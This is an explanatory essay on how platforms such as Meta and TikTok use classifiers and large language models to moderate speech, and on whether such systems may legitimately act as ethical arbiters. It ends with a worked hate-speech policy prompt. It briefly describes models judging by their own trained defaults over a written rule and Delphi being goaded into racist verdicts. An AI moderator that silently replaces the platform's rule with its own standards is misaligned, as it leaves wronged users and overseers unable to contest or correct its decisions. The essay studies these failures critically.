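# AI content moderators as ethical arbiters: how automated systems judge speech, and how to keep them answerable

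## How automated moderation works and where moral judgement enters

Content moderation is the work of deciding what people may post on an online service, what the service shows or promotes, and which accounts may stay. There is too much content for staff to read it all. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, counts hundreds of billions of pieces of content on the two services each quarter, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). So people write the rules and software does most of the enforcing. This was already true when the Oversight Board published the lessons from its cases in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024). Meta created the Board to rule on selected moderation decisions and advise it on policy.

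Older moderation systems recognise copies of known files or estimate how closely a post resembles past violations. Platforms now also use large language models (LLMs), which are trained on vast amounts of text and can take a written rule and a post and return a verdict with reasons. Platforms can therefore automate decisions that they used to pass to a person. Many of these decisions depend on what counts as harm, decency or respect.

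### One post's path through the system

Suppose a woman receives a private message that calls her a slur. She posts a screenshot showing the sender's name, with the line "This is what he sent me last night." She wants other people to know how he behaves. The platform forbids hate speech but lets people repeat hateful words to condemn them.

When Meta's software detects a likely violation in a post a user is about to publish, it shows an alert, and the user can edit the post or drop it. Over twelve weeks in 2023, more than 100 million pieces of content set off such alerts. The woman ignores the alert and publishes her post.

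The system next checks whether an image or video is a copy of one that somebody has already judged. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) explains that this technique, called hashing, turns a file into a string of characters and compares it with the strings of judged files. Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid used it in 2009 to build PhotoDNA, which finds known images of child sexual abuse. Meta keeps judged images and videos in its Media Matching Service banks, and its system applies the action set for that bank to every new copy.

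The woman's screenshot is new, so it has no match. If it had spread and a reviewer had put it in a bank as hate speech, the system would have taken down every later copy too, including those her friends shared in support. Similarly, one reviewer mistakenly banked a cartoon about police violence in Colombia, and Meta's system removed it en masse. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, but the cartoon stayed in the bank until the case reached the Oversight Board.

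The post then goes to a classifier, a model that scores how likely the post is to break a rule. A classifier learns from labels, which are judgements, usually by people, about whether sample posts break the rule. The platform also picks one or more thresholds, the scores above which the system acts. Kayyali describes hate speech classifiers that send a post to a human reviewer at a lower score and remove it automatically only at a very high one. Meta's classifiers also take into account how severe the violation would be and how widely the post is spreading.

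Screenshots are hard for such a model because the slur is in the picture and the woman's purpose is in the caption. An early Oversight Board case shows what can happen when software misses the text that explains an image. An Instagram user in Brazil posted photographs of breast cancer symptoms, and a classifier trained to detect nudity removed them, although the image had "Breast Cancer" written in Portuguese at the top. Meta later improved how its software detects such signals. Over thirty days in early 2023, the change helped send 2,500 posts to human review that the system would previously have removed.

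An LLM may now make that judgement. In January 2025 Meta disclosed that it had begun to use LLMs for a "second opinion" on some content before acting. An LLM can read the rule, the text of the screenshot and the caption together, and may well conclude that the woman is quoting the slur to condemn it. It may also get this wrong and give fluent reasons for its mistake. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) lists sarcasm, humour and coded language among the things LLMs still struggle with.

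If the software does not reach a decision, a human reviewer, who often works for a contractor, looks at the post. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the firms that have supplied Meta with moderators.

Then the platform acts. Besides removing a post, it can put a warning screen over it, limit it to adults, or stop recommending it. Meta did all three with a video of hostages whom Hamas had kidnapped on 7 October 2023, after first taking the video down. A violation can also count against the account, and enough violations lead to limits on posting or the loss of the account. Automation is so fast that an account can accumulate several violations before a person reviews any of them. Abusive messages usually come in numbers, so a woman who posts five screenshots of them in a week could lose her account.

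Finally, the platform notifies her, and she can appeal. The appeal may also be decided without human review. When an Instagram user posted footage of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza, Meta's system removed it and then rejected the user's appeal, both times based on a classifier score. This was a wrongful removal, or false positive, in which a platform acts against a post that broke no rule. The opposite error is a miss, or false negative, in which a post that broke a rule stays up.

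### Why the hate speech question is a moral one

Deciding whether the woman's screenshot breaks the hate speech rule sounds like a question of fact, but it requires someone to judge what she meant to do, who could be hurt, and the circumstances around the post.

Her intent decides whether the exception for condemnation applies. The caption is weak evidence of it, since a person who enjoys spreading slurs can also write "look what somebody said". If the post stays up, other people whom the slur targets will see it again, and the sender may face a crowd of angry strangers. Taking it down also does harm, because it silences the person who was abused and protects the one who abused her. There is no set weight for any of these considerations. The relevant context includes whether the two of them know each other, whether the sender holds public office, and whether the word is an insult where they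 live or one that its targets have reclaimed.

Searching for a slur does not establish whether a post is an attack. The woman's post contains the slur but attacks no one, and other posts attack people in language that a word filter would pass. In a Polish case that the Oversight Board decided, a Facebook user posted a picture of a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with a text about curtains that hang themselves and a mention of spring cleaning. The post was a call for transgender people to kill themselves, but Meta's automated systems missed it and it stayed up.

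Her situation is not rare. People often tell the Board that Meta has removed posts that drew attention to hate speech in order to condemn or mock it, because the automated systems, and sometimes the human reviewers, could not tell such posts from hate speech itself. On the Board's recommendation, Meta let users state such a purpose when they appeal. In February 2024 it received more than seven million appeals against removals under its hate speech rules. Eight in ten of the people appealing used the new option, and one in five of those, roughly 1.1 million, said they had meant to raise awareness. Some of them were surely making excuses, since anyone can tick the box. But even if most were, the number of genuine cases would still be too large to dismiss.

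### Three roles a machine can have

The more a rule leaves open to interpretation, the more moral judgement a machine exercises in applying it. This section distinguishes three roles.

A machine may apply a rule whose meaning people have already settled. The clearest example is matching known images of child sexual abuse, where a person has already examined the file and the software only has to recognise it. If the software mistakes a different picture for a copy, the error is factual. Whoever added the file to the bank of known images made the moral judgement. In the case of the Colombian cartoon, the matching worked as designed, but the reviewer who added the cartoon to the bank had judged it badly.

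Even a settled rule needs somebody to notice when it gives a bad result. Meta removed a comment in which a supporter of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny called another user a "cowardly bot". The Oversight Board accepted that a strict reading of the bullying rule might support the removal, but overturned it as a disproportionate limit on speech.

When a policy uses a vague phrase such as "raising awareness", a machine may also determine, post by post, what the phrase covers. Say an LLM leaves the woman's screenshot up but removes the same screenshot when another user shares it with a laughing emoji. It has then applied a distinction between condemnation and ridicule that nobody wrote down. Over millions of posts, such verdicts become the working rule, even if the published rule differs. A hate speech classifier does the same thing less visibly. It extends the labels it was trained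 on to posts that no labeller saw, and it returns a number without explaining how it was reached.

A machine may instead decide by its own standards. A platform openly allows this if it asks a model whether a post is "acceptable" without giving it a rule. It can also happen by accident, when the model has a rule but its training pushes it towards a different verdict. A model that rejects almost any text containing a slur would remove the woman's post despite the written exception, and from outside this would look exactly like an ordinary error. The Oversight Board's co-chairs raised a similar concern in March 2026. *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, by Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, refers to LLMs "effectively deciding what speech should stay" on platforms without human rights necessarily being at the core of the decision.

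The term "ethical arbiter" fits a machine that decides what a vague rule means or judges by its own standards, but not a matching bank. One platform can run all of these at once, and the same LLM may apply a settled rule to one post and interpret a vague one for the next.

### The changeover at Meta

Meta is the main current example of a platform handing such judgements to LLMs. On 19 March 2026 the company announced that it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. Meta (2026) promised that each system would take over only once it had consistently done better than the existing methods. Its examples of suitable work were repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas where offenders keep changing their tactics, such as scams and drug sales. Bloomberg Law reported the same day that the new tools run on LLMs.

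A companion page, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), describes the work that people still do. They write the policies, train and test the models, and make the most complex and consequential decisions. Meta's two examples of such decisions are the final ruling on an appeal against a disabled account and reports to law enforcement. It is not clear that this covers the woman with the screenshot, who has lost a post but still has a working account. Meta says that users can still appeal, but does not promise that a person will read the appeal. Her case might qualify as complex, but on most posts software has to identify which cases are complex.

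Part of the change came much faster than "the next few years" suggests. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) summarizes a Financial Times report from June, which said that LLMs had already replaced half of all human review requests and that Meta wanted them to handle 90% of moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* puts the target above 90% and says LLMs replaced half of the review requests in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's statement in March 2026 that it was only beginning to deploy the systems. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, describes the target as a share of the workforce, but it is a share of review tasks for only some types of content.

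That figure covers only the requests for human review that remained after classifiers and matching banks had made most decisions automatically. These requests include posts that a classifier could not settle with confidence, so the half that LLMs took on probably involved a good deal of filling in vague rules. However, neither account of the report breaks the requests down by type, and many may have been routine questions about spam.

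Both accounts also report that the models learned from past decisions by human reviewers, and that Meta told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. Meta stresses that its Community Standards, the published rules, stay the same throughout. This offers limited reassurance, because much of a vague rule's meaning comes from how it is applied, and a different model can apply the same text differently.

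The June figure for the LLMs' share of reviews is still the latest. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), which covers January to June, credits LLMs with reducing the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, but doesn't give their share of reviews. In November, employees told the Guardian that they worked in "skeleton teams". *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that layoffs had cut some groups by half or two-thirds, whereas Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that some teams were left with two-thirds or half of their people. The employees also complained of wrongful removals. Meta answered that its tests show the new systems make fewer mistakes than humans. The Oversight Board, which has had confidential early access to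 Meta's system, is preparing guidance on LLM moderation for the whole industry.

TikTok is moving the same way. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) describes a turn to "AI-first moderation", and TRT Haber's *TikTok yüzlerce çalışanı yapay zeka ile içerik denetimi kapsamında işten çıkarıyor* reports that the company announced it would lay off hundreds of moderators. Users published more than 42.2 billion videos on TikTok between April and June 2026, according to company figures in allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). TikTok removed about 188.3 million of them and reinstated around 6.3 million after appeals. Automated systems detected 97.4% of the violations, but that figure does not show how many of the removals a person looked at before they took effect.

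## Deciding which judgements to hand to a machine

Meta and TikTok are handing judgements to software before anyone has settled which judgements it should make. Much of the criticism they attract is about mistakes, which better software can fix. In 2017 Perspective, a tool from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw that scores comments for toxicity, rated the word "Arabs" 63% toxic and the phrase "I love führer" 3%. Around the same time, YouTube's software removed thousands of videos that activists had uploaded as evidence of atrocities in Syria. In *Algorithmic content moderation*, Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach recount both episodes but argue that some objections would remain even if the software became perfectly accurate.

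A machine that judged accurately would still lack legitimacy, the right to decide a matter for others. Similarly, a spectator who knows the rules of football better than the referee has no right to send a player off.

The meaning of "perfectly accurate" is not obvious here. Feerst (2022), in *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation*, points out that people can agree on whether a picture shows a dog or a muffin, so a program can be right or wrong about it, but they do not agree on what hate speech is. Suppose, then, that the software always reaches the verdict that the platform's policy staff would reach if they had all day to discuss a post, including the one by the woman with the screenshot. Some objections to automated moderation would be weaker against such software, and others would be stronger.

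### Nobody chose the judge

Users did not elect the people who write a platform's rules and cannot vote them out. Gorwa and colleagues describe a worry that a fairly uniform Silicon Valley elite is setting speech rules for the whole world. In a polemical column, *The algorithm that hates for our own good*, Mahr (2025) argues that the "community" behind a platform's community standards is really a company whose shareholders define civility.

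Officials made a similar complaint in October 2025, when the free expression monitors of the United Nations, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, the Organization of American States and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights adopted the *Joint Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom*. They warned that a few large companies have disproportionate influence over public debate on AI, with little or no accountability. They also warned that AI moderation can lead to over-removal, discrimination and censorship, though they acknowledged that AI can help platforms detect hate speech and harassment.

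The usual reason given for automating these judgements is volume. Feerst puts the number of tweets at 500 million a day. At ten seconds per tweet, reading them all would take about 174,000 people working eight hours a day, every day of the year. Courts could not take on the disputes either, because a hearing for each one would, in Feerst's view, bankrupt everybody. Somebody has to decide, and the company does because it runs the service.

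Mahr rejects this, arguing that scale is a business choice and that companies built platforms too large for people to govern, then declared the machines indispensable. The argument has some merit, since older forums and bulletin boards had administrators who belonged to the community they moderated. But it is an argument for a different internet, and a platform that already exists has to do something with the woman's post tonight. Leaving everything up is also a choice about who gets to speak, because abuse drives people away. Behrensen (2023), in *Improving AI-mediated Hate Speech Detection*, recalls that after Elon Musk bought Twitter and dismissed many of its moderation staff, slurs, misinformation and impersonators flooded the site within days.

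Mahr wants people back as decision-makers whose judgement counts, but somebody then has to look at the material. Many reviewers are contractors in poorer countries, and the work can damage their mental health. Aswad and colleagues, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board, say one possible benefit of Meta's new systems is sparing reviewers the most odious content. This is a good reason to let software handle footage of beheadings, where there is usually little to debate. The screenshot is also unpleasant to read, but judging it takes thought, so the reason is weaker there.

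Like software, human reviewers are unelected and make mistakes. Replacing machines with people would not answer the objection that private companies rule on public speech. Aswad and colleagues make this argument when they call for independent oversight whether people or AI do the moderating. Their argument is sound, although the Board has an interest in it because the Board offers its services in the same statement.

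The people who set the rules were unelected before, but replacing reviewers with a model leaves fewer people between an instruction and its execution. Thousands of reviewers read a vague rule in slightly different ways, and they can object, resign or talk to a newspaper, as Meta's employees did in November. A single model applies much the same interpretation to every post, and the company can change that interpretation overnight by switching models. Our imaginary machine makes this worse, because it carries out whatever the policy staff want without resistance.

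### Outsiders cannot see the reasons

In March 2019 a gunman livestreamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand. Over the next 24 hours users tried to upload the video to Facebook at least 1.5 million times, and software blocked about 1.2 million of those attempts before anyone could see them. Facebook also added hashes of some 800 versions to a database of terrorist material that it shares with other large companies. Few people would want a person to deliberate over each copy. Yet when Gorwa and colleagues wrote about the database in 2020, even vetted researchers and trusted auditors could not inspect it. The companies had also begun experimenting with sharing lists of blocked web addresses, with no apparent oversight.

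Ordinary users have even less information. When a platform removes their post, they often cannot tell whether software was involved, let alone what it reacted to.

Defenders can fairly answer that human moderation was secretive too. Facebook published its detailed Community Standards only after years of pressure from researchers, journalists and activists. An LLM might improve matters because it can write an explanation for every post, which a reviewer with a long queue has no time to do. Aswad and colleagues count better explanations among the benefits that Meta's plans could deliver. But such an explanation may not reflect how the model reached its verdict.

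Even a perfectly accurate system would be open to this charge, because outsiders who cannot inspect it cannot know that it is accurate. Suppose the machine removes the woman's screenshot, a decision the policy staff would consider correct, but gives no reason. She cannot tell whether the problem was the slur, the sender's visible name or her caption, so she cannot post an acceptable version or argue that the rule is bad.

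A company can at least fix secrecy without giving up automation, by opening its records. Campaigners have changed their position accordingly. In April 2020 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that automated moderation had to be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. By 2026 the group had accepted that it would not be temporary, as the title of its later piece, *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), shows.

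### One standard for many cultures

The OSCE declaration warns that biased data and opaque training can make expression more uniform and erase linguistic and cultural diversity. Behrensen gives an example from Kenya, where political allegiance closely follows ethnicity. Hate speech rules typically protect ethnic groups but not the supporters of a party. A Kenyan post that abuses one party's voters may also be attacking an ethnic group, and it is unclear how a rule that assumes the two are separate applies to it. Code words are also hard to judge, as when some on the German far right call refugees *Goldstücke*, "golden nuggets", which looks like a compliment to anyone who doesn't know the usage.

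One argument for automation is that machines can cover more languages than any workforce. Meta claims that its new systems can work in 98% of the languages people speak online, and Aswad and colleagues have long wanted better moderation in languages that the industry neglects. Earlier software already helped in one of these languages, Burmese. After a public controversy about hate speech in Myanmar, Facebook improved its classifiers for the language, and removals that began with an automated flag rose by 39% in six months.

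A rise in removals does not show that the removals were right, and a model can be fluent in a language but lack information about the people involved in a local election. That information has to come from people. Behrensen describes a project that brought in fact-checkers and annotators from Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya, and considers it promising, but thinks that extending it beyond a handful of countries would take enormous amounts of labour. Udupa, Maronikolakis and Wisiorek (2023), who also worked with collaborative annotation, reported in *Ethical scaling for content moderation* that the systems of the time were severely limited in keeping pace with hateful language. LLMs have improved a great deal since then, and part of this gap will probably close.

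Even if the machine knew every local usage, somebody would still have to choose whose sense of offence the rule follows. Gorwa and colleagues argue that even a perfectly accurate classifier of toxic speech would affect groups unequally, because it has to apply some definitions of offence over others. If members of one group use a word affectionately among themselves and another group finds it unbearable whoever says it, the platform can't determine from cultural knowledge alone which group should prevail.

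### A political choice that looks technical

In 2019 Facebook said it found 99.6% of the terrorist propaganda it removed before anyone reported it. The company published such figures only for al-Qaeda and ISIS. They depend on which groups count as terrorists, and governments and their opponents regularly disagree about that. Gorwa and colleagues use the term de-politicisation for the way a technical figure can hide a political question like this one. They compare it with spam filtering, where what counts as unsolicited mail was once a real question, but hardly anyone thinks about it now that the filters work well. They fear that people could stop noticing speech rules in the same way, and the rules would be hardest to notice if the machine made no mistakes.

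Feerst warns, "Don't confuse a subjectivity problem for an accuracy problem". If fifty people cannot agree whether a post breaks a rule, or whether the rule should exist, automation only produces the same disputed outcomes faster and in greater numbers.

One answer is that automation at least makes these judgements consistently. Two tired reviewers may disagree about the woman's screenshot, so that her post comes down while another user's identical post stays up, which is unfair whatever the right verdict is. Consistency is a real advantage, and I would not dismiss it with talk of politics, but it is only as good as the rule being applied. Facebook once designed its hate speech policy to treat all racial categories equally, which left "sub-categories" such as black children without protection. Applying that policy consistently would not have helped those children.

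Automation could also make the politics of moderation easier to see. To instruct an LLM, a company has to write down what it means by "raising awareness". If the company publishes its instructions, people can argue over that definition in a way they cannot argue over the habits of ten thousand reviewers.

Behrensen argues that the risk of abuse grows as hate speech detection becomes more accurate. Software that understands coded racism can also understand the coded language of dissidents in Iran or China, and governments already describe criticism as extremism or support for terrorism. Companies can abuse it too. Musk suspended an account that tracked his private jet and called its posts a form of doxxing, the publication of private details to expose someone to harm. Behrensen concludes that there are good reasons both to improve detection and to resist improving it. Resisting improvement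 seems to me to go too far, since a government that wants a censor can commission one even if Facebook's detector is clumsy. But the worry applies particularly well to LLMs, because a classifier needs new training data to detect a different kind of speech, whereas an LLM may need only a different instruction.

### Delphi, a machine for moral verdicts

A moderation model normally has a rule to apply. In October 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released Delphi, a model named after the Greek oracle, which had no such rule. Visitors to its website typed in a situation and received a moral verdict.

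Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, built Delphi by training a language model on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, which paid online workers had made for existing datasets. For one dataset, workers had marked whether social media posts were offensive and whether the writer meant to offend. Those two questions are much of what a moderator has to decide about the woman's screenshot. The team also adapted Delphi to detect hate speech.

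Each training example pairs a situation *s* with a judgement *j* that a person gave. The model assigns a probability *p*(*j* | *s*) to that judgement, and training adjusts the model to make the judgements people gave more probable, usually by minimising the sum of −log *p*(*j* | *s*) over all the pairs. A model that has learned this well can estimate how the same population would judge a new situation, but nothing in the procedure checks whether the population is right.

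Delphi was good at the task, giving the "correct" judgement on 92.8% of examples it had not seen, against 60.2% for OpenAI's GPT-3. It called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. But the public soon found cases it handled badly. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but called spending $15 billion wasteful. Visitors also got it to give racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts. Within days the website carried a disclaimer, and soon afterwards users had to accept terms and conditions before asking anything.

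The more lasting criticism does not depend on these widely reported blunders. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) object to averaging moral opinions at all. In a contest that the statistician Francis Galton described in 1907, people guessed the weight of an ox, and the average guess came very close. Averaging worked because the ox had an actual weight for the guesses to converge on. A moral question has no such measurement, and the average answer tends to be the majority's. In parts of Europe most people hold prejudices against Roma, and a model trained on their judgements could reproduce those prejudices.

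Jiang and colleagues presented Delphi as descriptive, a model of what people think and not of what is right. Talat and colleagues reply that the answer "it's wrong" is an instruction about how to behave, whatever the system's makers intended. Societies also change their minds through argument, as they did over slavery and homosexuality, and people cannot argue with an average of judgements. It is also unclear whom to hold responsible, since the workers who supplied the judgements have no control over what the model does with them, the model cannot be held to account, and the verdict appears to come from common sense in general. The revised version of the paper, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022), calls such models "unsafe at any accuracy".

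An LLM that applies a published rule differs from Delphi in an important way, because people can blame and lobby the rule's author. The objections to Delphi still apply where the rule doesn't cover a case and the model relies on its training instead. Talat and colleagues would prefer machines that follow safety rules without any moral reasoning, much as a seat belt does. That works for matching posts against a bank of known images, but not for telling condemnation from ridicule. On a large platform, a person or a machine has to make that judgement, because the post will be either up or down even if both decline to make it.

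Delphi's makers have conceded some points to their critics. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi as a system that predicts the moral judgements of US participants, who were mainly educated, white online workers. The paper acknowledges that the system has pervasive biases and limited cultural awareness. It still reports the 92.8% figure, but now as the share of predictions that match the workers' labels.

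Jiang and colleagues also defend the method, arguing that starting from many people's judgements leaves less room for the researchers' own values than starting from principles the researchers have picked. They take the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for patterns in people's considered judgements and later added that principles of justice must be able to correct those judgements. They accept that Delphi supplies only the patterns, not the correcting principles. For a platform, such a principle would be a rule that protects Roma users even where most of their neighbours would not. This again raises the question of who has the legitimate authority to set the rule.

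Matching human opinion is still the usual test. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of LLMs, and found that they focus mainly on whether models match human judgements on carefully chosen scenarios.

### Being trusted and having the right to decide

Delphi's website drew more than four million queries. Many were surely jokes or attempts to trip it up, but even a sincere request for a judgement does not give anyone the power to enforce it. If the woman asks a chatbot whether to post her screenshot, she can follow its answer or ignore it. She has no such choice if the same model removes the post on the platform's behalf.

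People can also put up with a decision without accepting it. Some TikTok users who never got their videos back may have agreed with the removal, while others may have thought an appeal was pointless. Feerst believes that many people dislike machines ruling on something as human as speech, and that this is one reason why so many laws provide for appeals, but gives no measurements. The dislike could fade as people get used to the machines, but greater trust would not give the machines any more right to decide.

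Votes on a forum show which replies its members endorse, and how a model's advice can differ from them. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) examines r/relationship_advice, a section of Reddit where people describe their relationships and others vote on the replies. For 11,565 posts, van Nuenen compared the highest-voted substantial comment with advice from four inexpensive models made by Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, using word lists to measure the style of each answer.

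The models used terms such as "red flag" about as often as the commenters, but were much less likely to tell anyone to leave. On a scale of how far the wording favoured leaving, the comments scored 0.58 and the models between 0.20 and 0.40. The gap was wider on 153 posts, many about controlling partners or infidelity, where at least 70% of the comments leaned towards leaving. On those posts, the top comments scored 0.87 and the models between 0.34 and 0.57.

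The models were more cautious than the forum even when they recognised harm. On the 891 posts that all four models classified as involving harm, they scored 0.39 against the forum's 0.64. When van Nuenen told them to answer as a commenter on the forum would, the gap in advice to leave shrank by 38%. So part of the difference is a default that whoever writes the instructions can change.

The forum is unusually blunt, and van Nuenen does not treat its advice as correct. A cautious model might give some of these people better advice. The study concerns advice rather than removals, and it measures how far the models depart from the forum's norms, not which answers people would accept. For moderation, it matters that the members had voted for their way of talking and nobody had voted for the models'. A moderator with the same defaults might treat the forum's most popular advice as hostility. The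 members' votes give them some claim to set the tone of their own discussions, but no authority over the partners they condemn, who have no say.

If neither accuracy nor trust gives a moderator the right to decide, the right has to come from the arrangements around it. A speed camera has no authority of its own, but a public body sets the limit, a sign displays it, and drivers can contest a fine in court. Few people feel that the camera usurps anyone's authority. They would feel differently about a camera that decided for itself what counted as inconsiderate driving and fined people for it. Platforms are not public bodies, and their rules have a weaker claim to obedience than a speed limit. Even so, a machine's role is easier to justify when it carries out a decision that identifiable people have made and must defend than when it makes the decision for them.

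### Sorting the decisions

Before handing a decision to a machine, a platform can ask how contested the rule is, how serious an error would be, and whether anyone could undo the error.

A platform can find out how contested a rule is by giving the rule and a set of real posts to people from the groups concerned and seeing whether they agree. If they differ over whether a blurred photograph shows a weapon, a better model may help. If they agree on every fact about the woman's screenshot but still differ over whether to remove it, they disagree about values. A better model can't resolve that disagreement and will only take one side more fluently.

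An assessment of gravity has to cover both wrongful removals and missed violations. Wrongly removing a holiday photograph is a nuisance, but wrongly removing evidence of a war crime may help the perpetrator. Failing to remove a threat or an intimate image shared without consent can be even worse.

Undoing a moderation error depends as much on timing as on technology. A platform can restore any post it has kept, but restoring a call to attend a protest is useless once the protest is over. Similarly, if the system misses an intimate image, removing it later does not retrieve the copies people have already saved.

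The answers lead to different divisions of labour:

| Decision | How contested is the rule? | How grave is an error? | Can anyone undo it? | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a copy of a known child abuse image | Hardly at all | Grave if a copy gets through | A wrongful block, yes; the spread of an image, no | Software, while people check what enters the bank |
| Removing bulk spam | Little | Usually slight | Yes | Software |
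| Putting a warning screen over graphic footage | Somewhat | Usually slight | Yes | Software, while people check samples |
| Removing the woman's screenshot | Highly | Serious for her and for the people the slur targets | Partly, if it happens quickly | A person, after software has flagged it |
| Hiding a veiled call for a group to kill themselves | The rule is clear, but its application may not be | Possibly fatal if the post stays up | A short wrongful block, yes; a death, no | Software may hide it at once, and a person reviews it soon |
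| Closing an account for good or reporting someone to the police | Depends on the rule | Grave | Often not | A person, before anything happens |
| Settling whether a reclaimed slur counts as hate speech | Highly | The error recurs in every later case | Only by changing the rule | People, in public |

In general, the case for having a person decide gets stronger as the rule becomes more contested and as mistakes become more serious or harder to reverse. The exception is an emergency in which waiting would cause irreversible harm. Software should then be free to act first, as long as its action is temporary and a person reviews it soon.

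Meta's division of labour covers only part of this, because its examples of decisions that people keep are grave and hard to reverse. A contested rule with a small penalty can still go to the machine. The OSCE declaration covers more cases, asking companies to offer human oversight of an appeal when the content, the political or cultural setting or the severity of the measure calls for closer attention to context. The screenshot would qualify, but only on appeal, after the woman's post has been removed.

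Platforms carry too many posts for people to review them all, but people could review the posts where the rule is most in dispute. In February 2024, roughly 1.1 million people told Meta in their appeals that they had meant to raise awareness. If a reviewer spent two minutes on each appeal and worked 150 hours a month, Meta would need about 245 reviewers. That estimate leaves out the people who never appealed, and reviewers would need the right languages and more than two minutes for the hard cases. Even several times that number of reviewers would be a modest expense for a company of Meta's size.

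Someone still has to find those posts, and relying on the model's confidence scores to do it is risky, since a model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. Deciding in advance which categories go to a person is safer. A platform could decide that software may not remove a post under the hate speech rule on its own if the slur appears in a quotation or a screenshot. Software would still have to recognise the screenshot, but that is much closer to identifying an object in a photo than to making an ethical judgement.

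## Writing a rule that a machine can apply

Even where people decide the contested posts, software has to find those posts and decide the rest. For both tasks, it needs the platform's rule in a form it can use. A platform can train a classifier on thousands of posts that people have labelled, or it can give an LLM the text of the rule along with each post. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) named the second method after its central idea, which is to use the policy as the prompt, the written instruction to the model.

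### Examples and instructions

A classifier learns a hate speech rule only from the labels that annotators give to sample posts, not from the annotators' written guidelines. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the classifier has to infer the policy from what the posts labelled unsafe have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. If the sample contains few screenshots like the woman's, the classifier may never learn the exception for condemnation, however clearly the guidelines state it.

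Anyone with access to the labels can look up how annotators treated each screenshot. Palla and colleagues add that thousands of other labels dilute one annotator's mistake. But nobody can read the rule the classifier learns, because it exists only as numbers inside the model. Changing the rule is also slow. To add an exception, the platform has to relabel the affected posts, which is often impractical, and retrain the classifier.

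With policy-as-prompt, staff can read the rule, and an edit applies to the next post. But they cannot tell how an LLM will interpret "demeaning" until they see its decisions, and a badly chosen word can affect every post the model judges. The platform therefore still needs labelled posts to check that the model applies the rule as intended, and it must decide whose labels to use.

### Drafting a hate speech rule

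OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which the company prepared with the safety-tools organisation ROOST, recommends four parts for a policy prompt: an instruction, definitions of the key terms, criteria for what does and does not violate the policy, and short examples from both sides of the line. The instruction also has to fix the exact form of the answer, because other software will act on it. A first draft might look like this:

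> Instruction: Judge the post's text, image and caption together. Answer VIOLATES, ALLOWED or REVIEW, then give the number of the deciding clause.
>
> Definitions: A protected group is a group who share a race, ethnicity, religion, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation or disability. A slur is a word that demeans people for belonging to such a group.
>
> 1. VIOLATES: The post contains a slur, calls for violence against a protected group, or describes its members as animals.
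>
> 2. ALLOWED: The post does none of the things in clause 1.
>
> Examples: A post that calls a religious group "rats" gets the answer VIOLATES, 1. "Their church should pay taxes" gets ALLOWED, 2.

This draft is a bad rule because a model that applies it correctly has to answer "VIOLATES, 1" for the woman's screenshot, which contains a slur.

The obvious repair is to allow slurs in posts "intended to raise awareness", but then the model has to guess what she intended. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, describe a small moderation model and the rules they wrote to train it. They left out any criterion that depends on the author's intentions or on whether a claim is true, because they wanted people who applied a rule separately to reach the same verdict. An exception can instead refer to things that a reader can find in the post:

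> 3. ALLOWED, overriding clause 1: The slur or attack appears only in a quotation or screenshot of another person's message, and the poster, in their own words, objects to the message or reports having received it.
>
> 4. REVIEW, overriding clause 1: The slur or attack appears only in such a quotation or screenshot, and the poster adds no words or does not make clear whether they approve.
>
> For example, a screenshot of a slur with "Got this from my landlord today" is ALLOWED under clause 3. The same screenshot with "lol" goes to REVIEW under clause 4.

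A model that applies the clauses correctly should now change its verdict on the woman's post without letting every slur through:

| Post | Clauses 1 and 2 | All four clauses |
|---|---|---|
| The woman's screenshot with "This is what he sent me last night" | VIOLATES, 1 | ALLOWED, 3 |
| The same screenshot with only a laughing emoji | VIOLATES, 1 | REVIEW, 4 |
| The same screenshot with "He's right about all of them" | VIOLATES, 1 | VIOLATES, 1 |
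| The same slur, typed at another user | VIOLATES, 1 | VIOLATES, 1 |

The REVIEW answer sends the post to a person. OpenAI recommends an escalation path like this for ambiguous cases, and advises against words such as "usually", which leave the model to decide when the rule applies. Screenshots that the model marks VIOLATES can also go to a reviewer.

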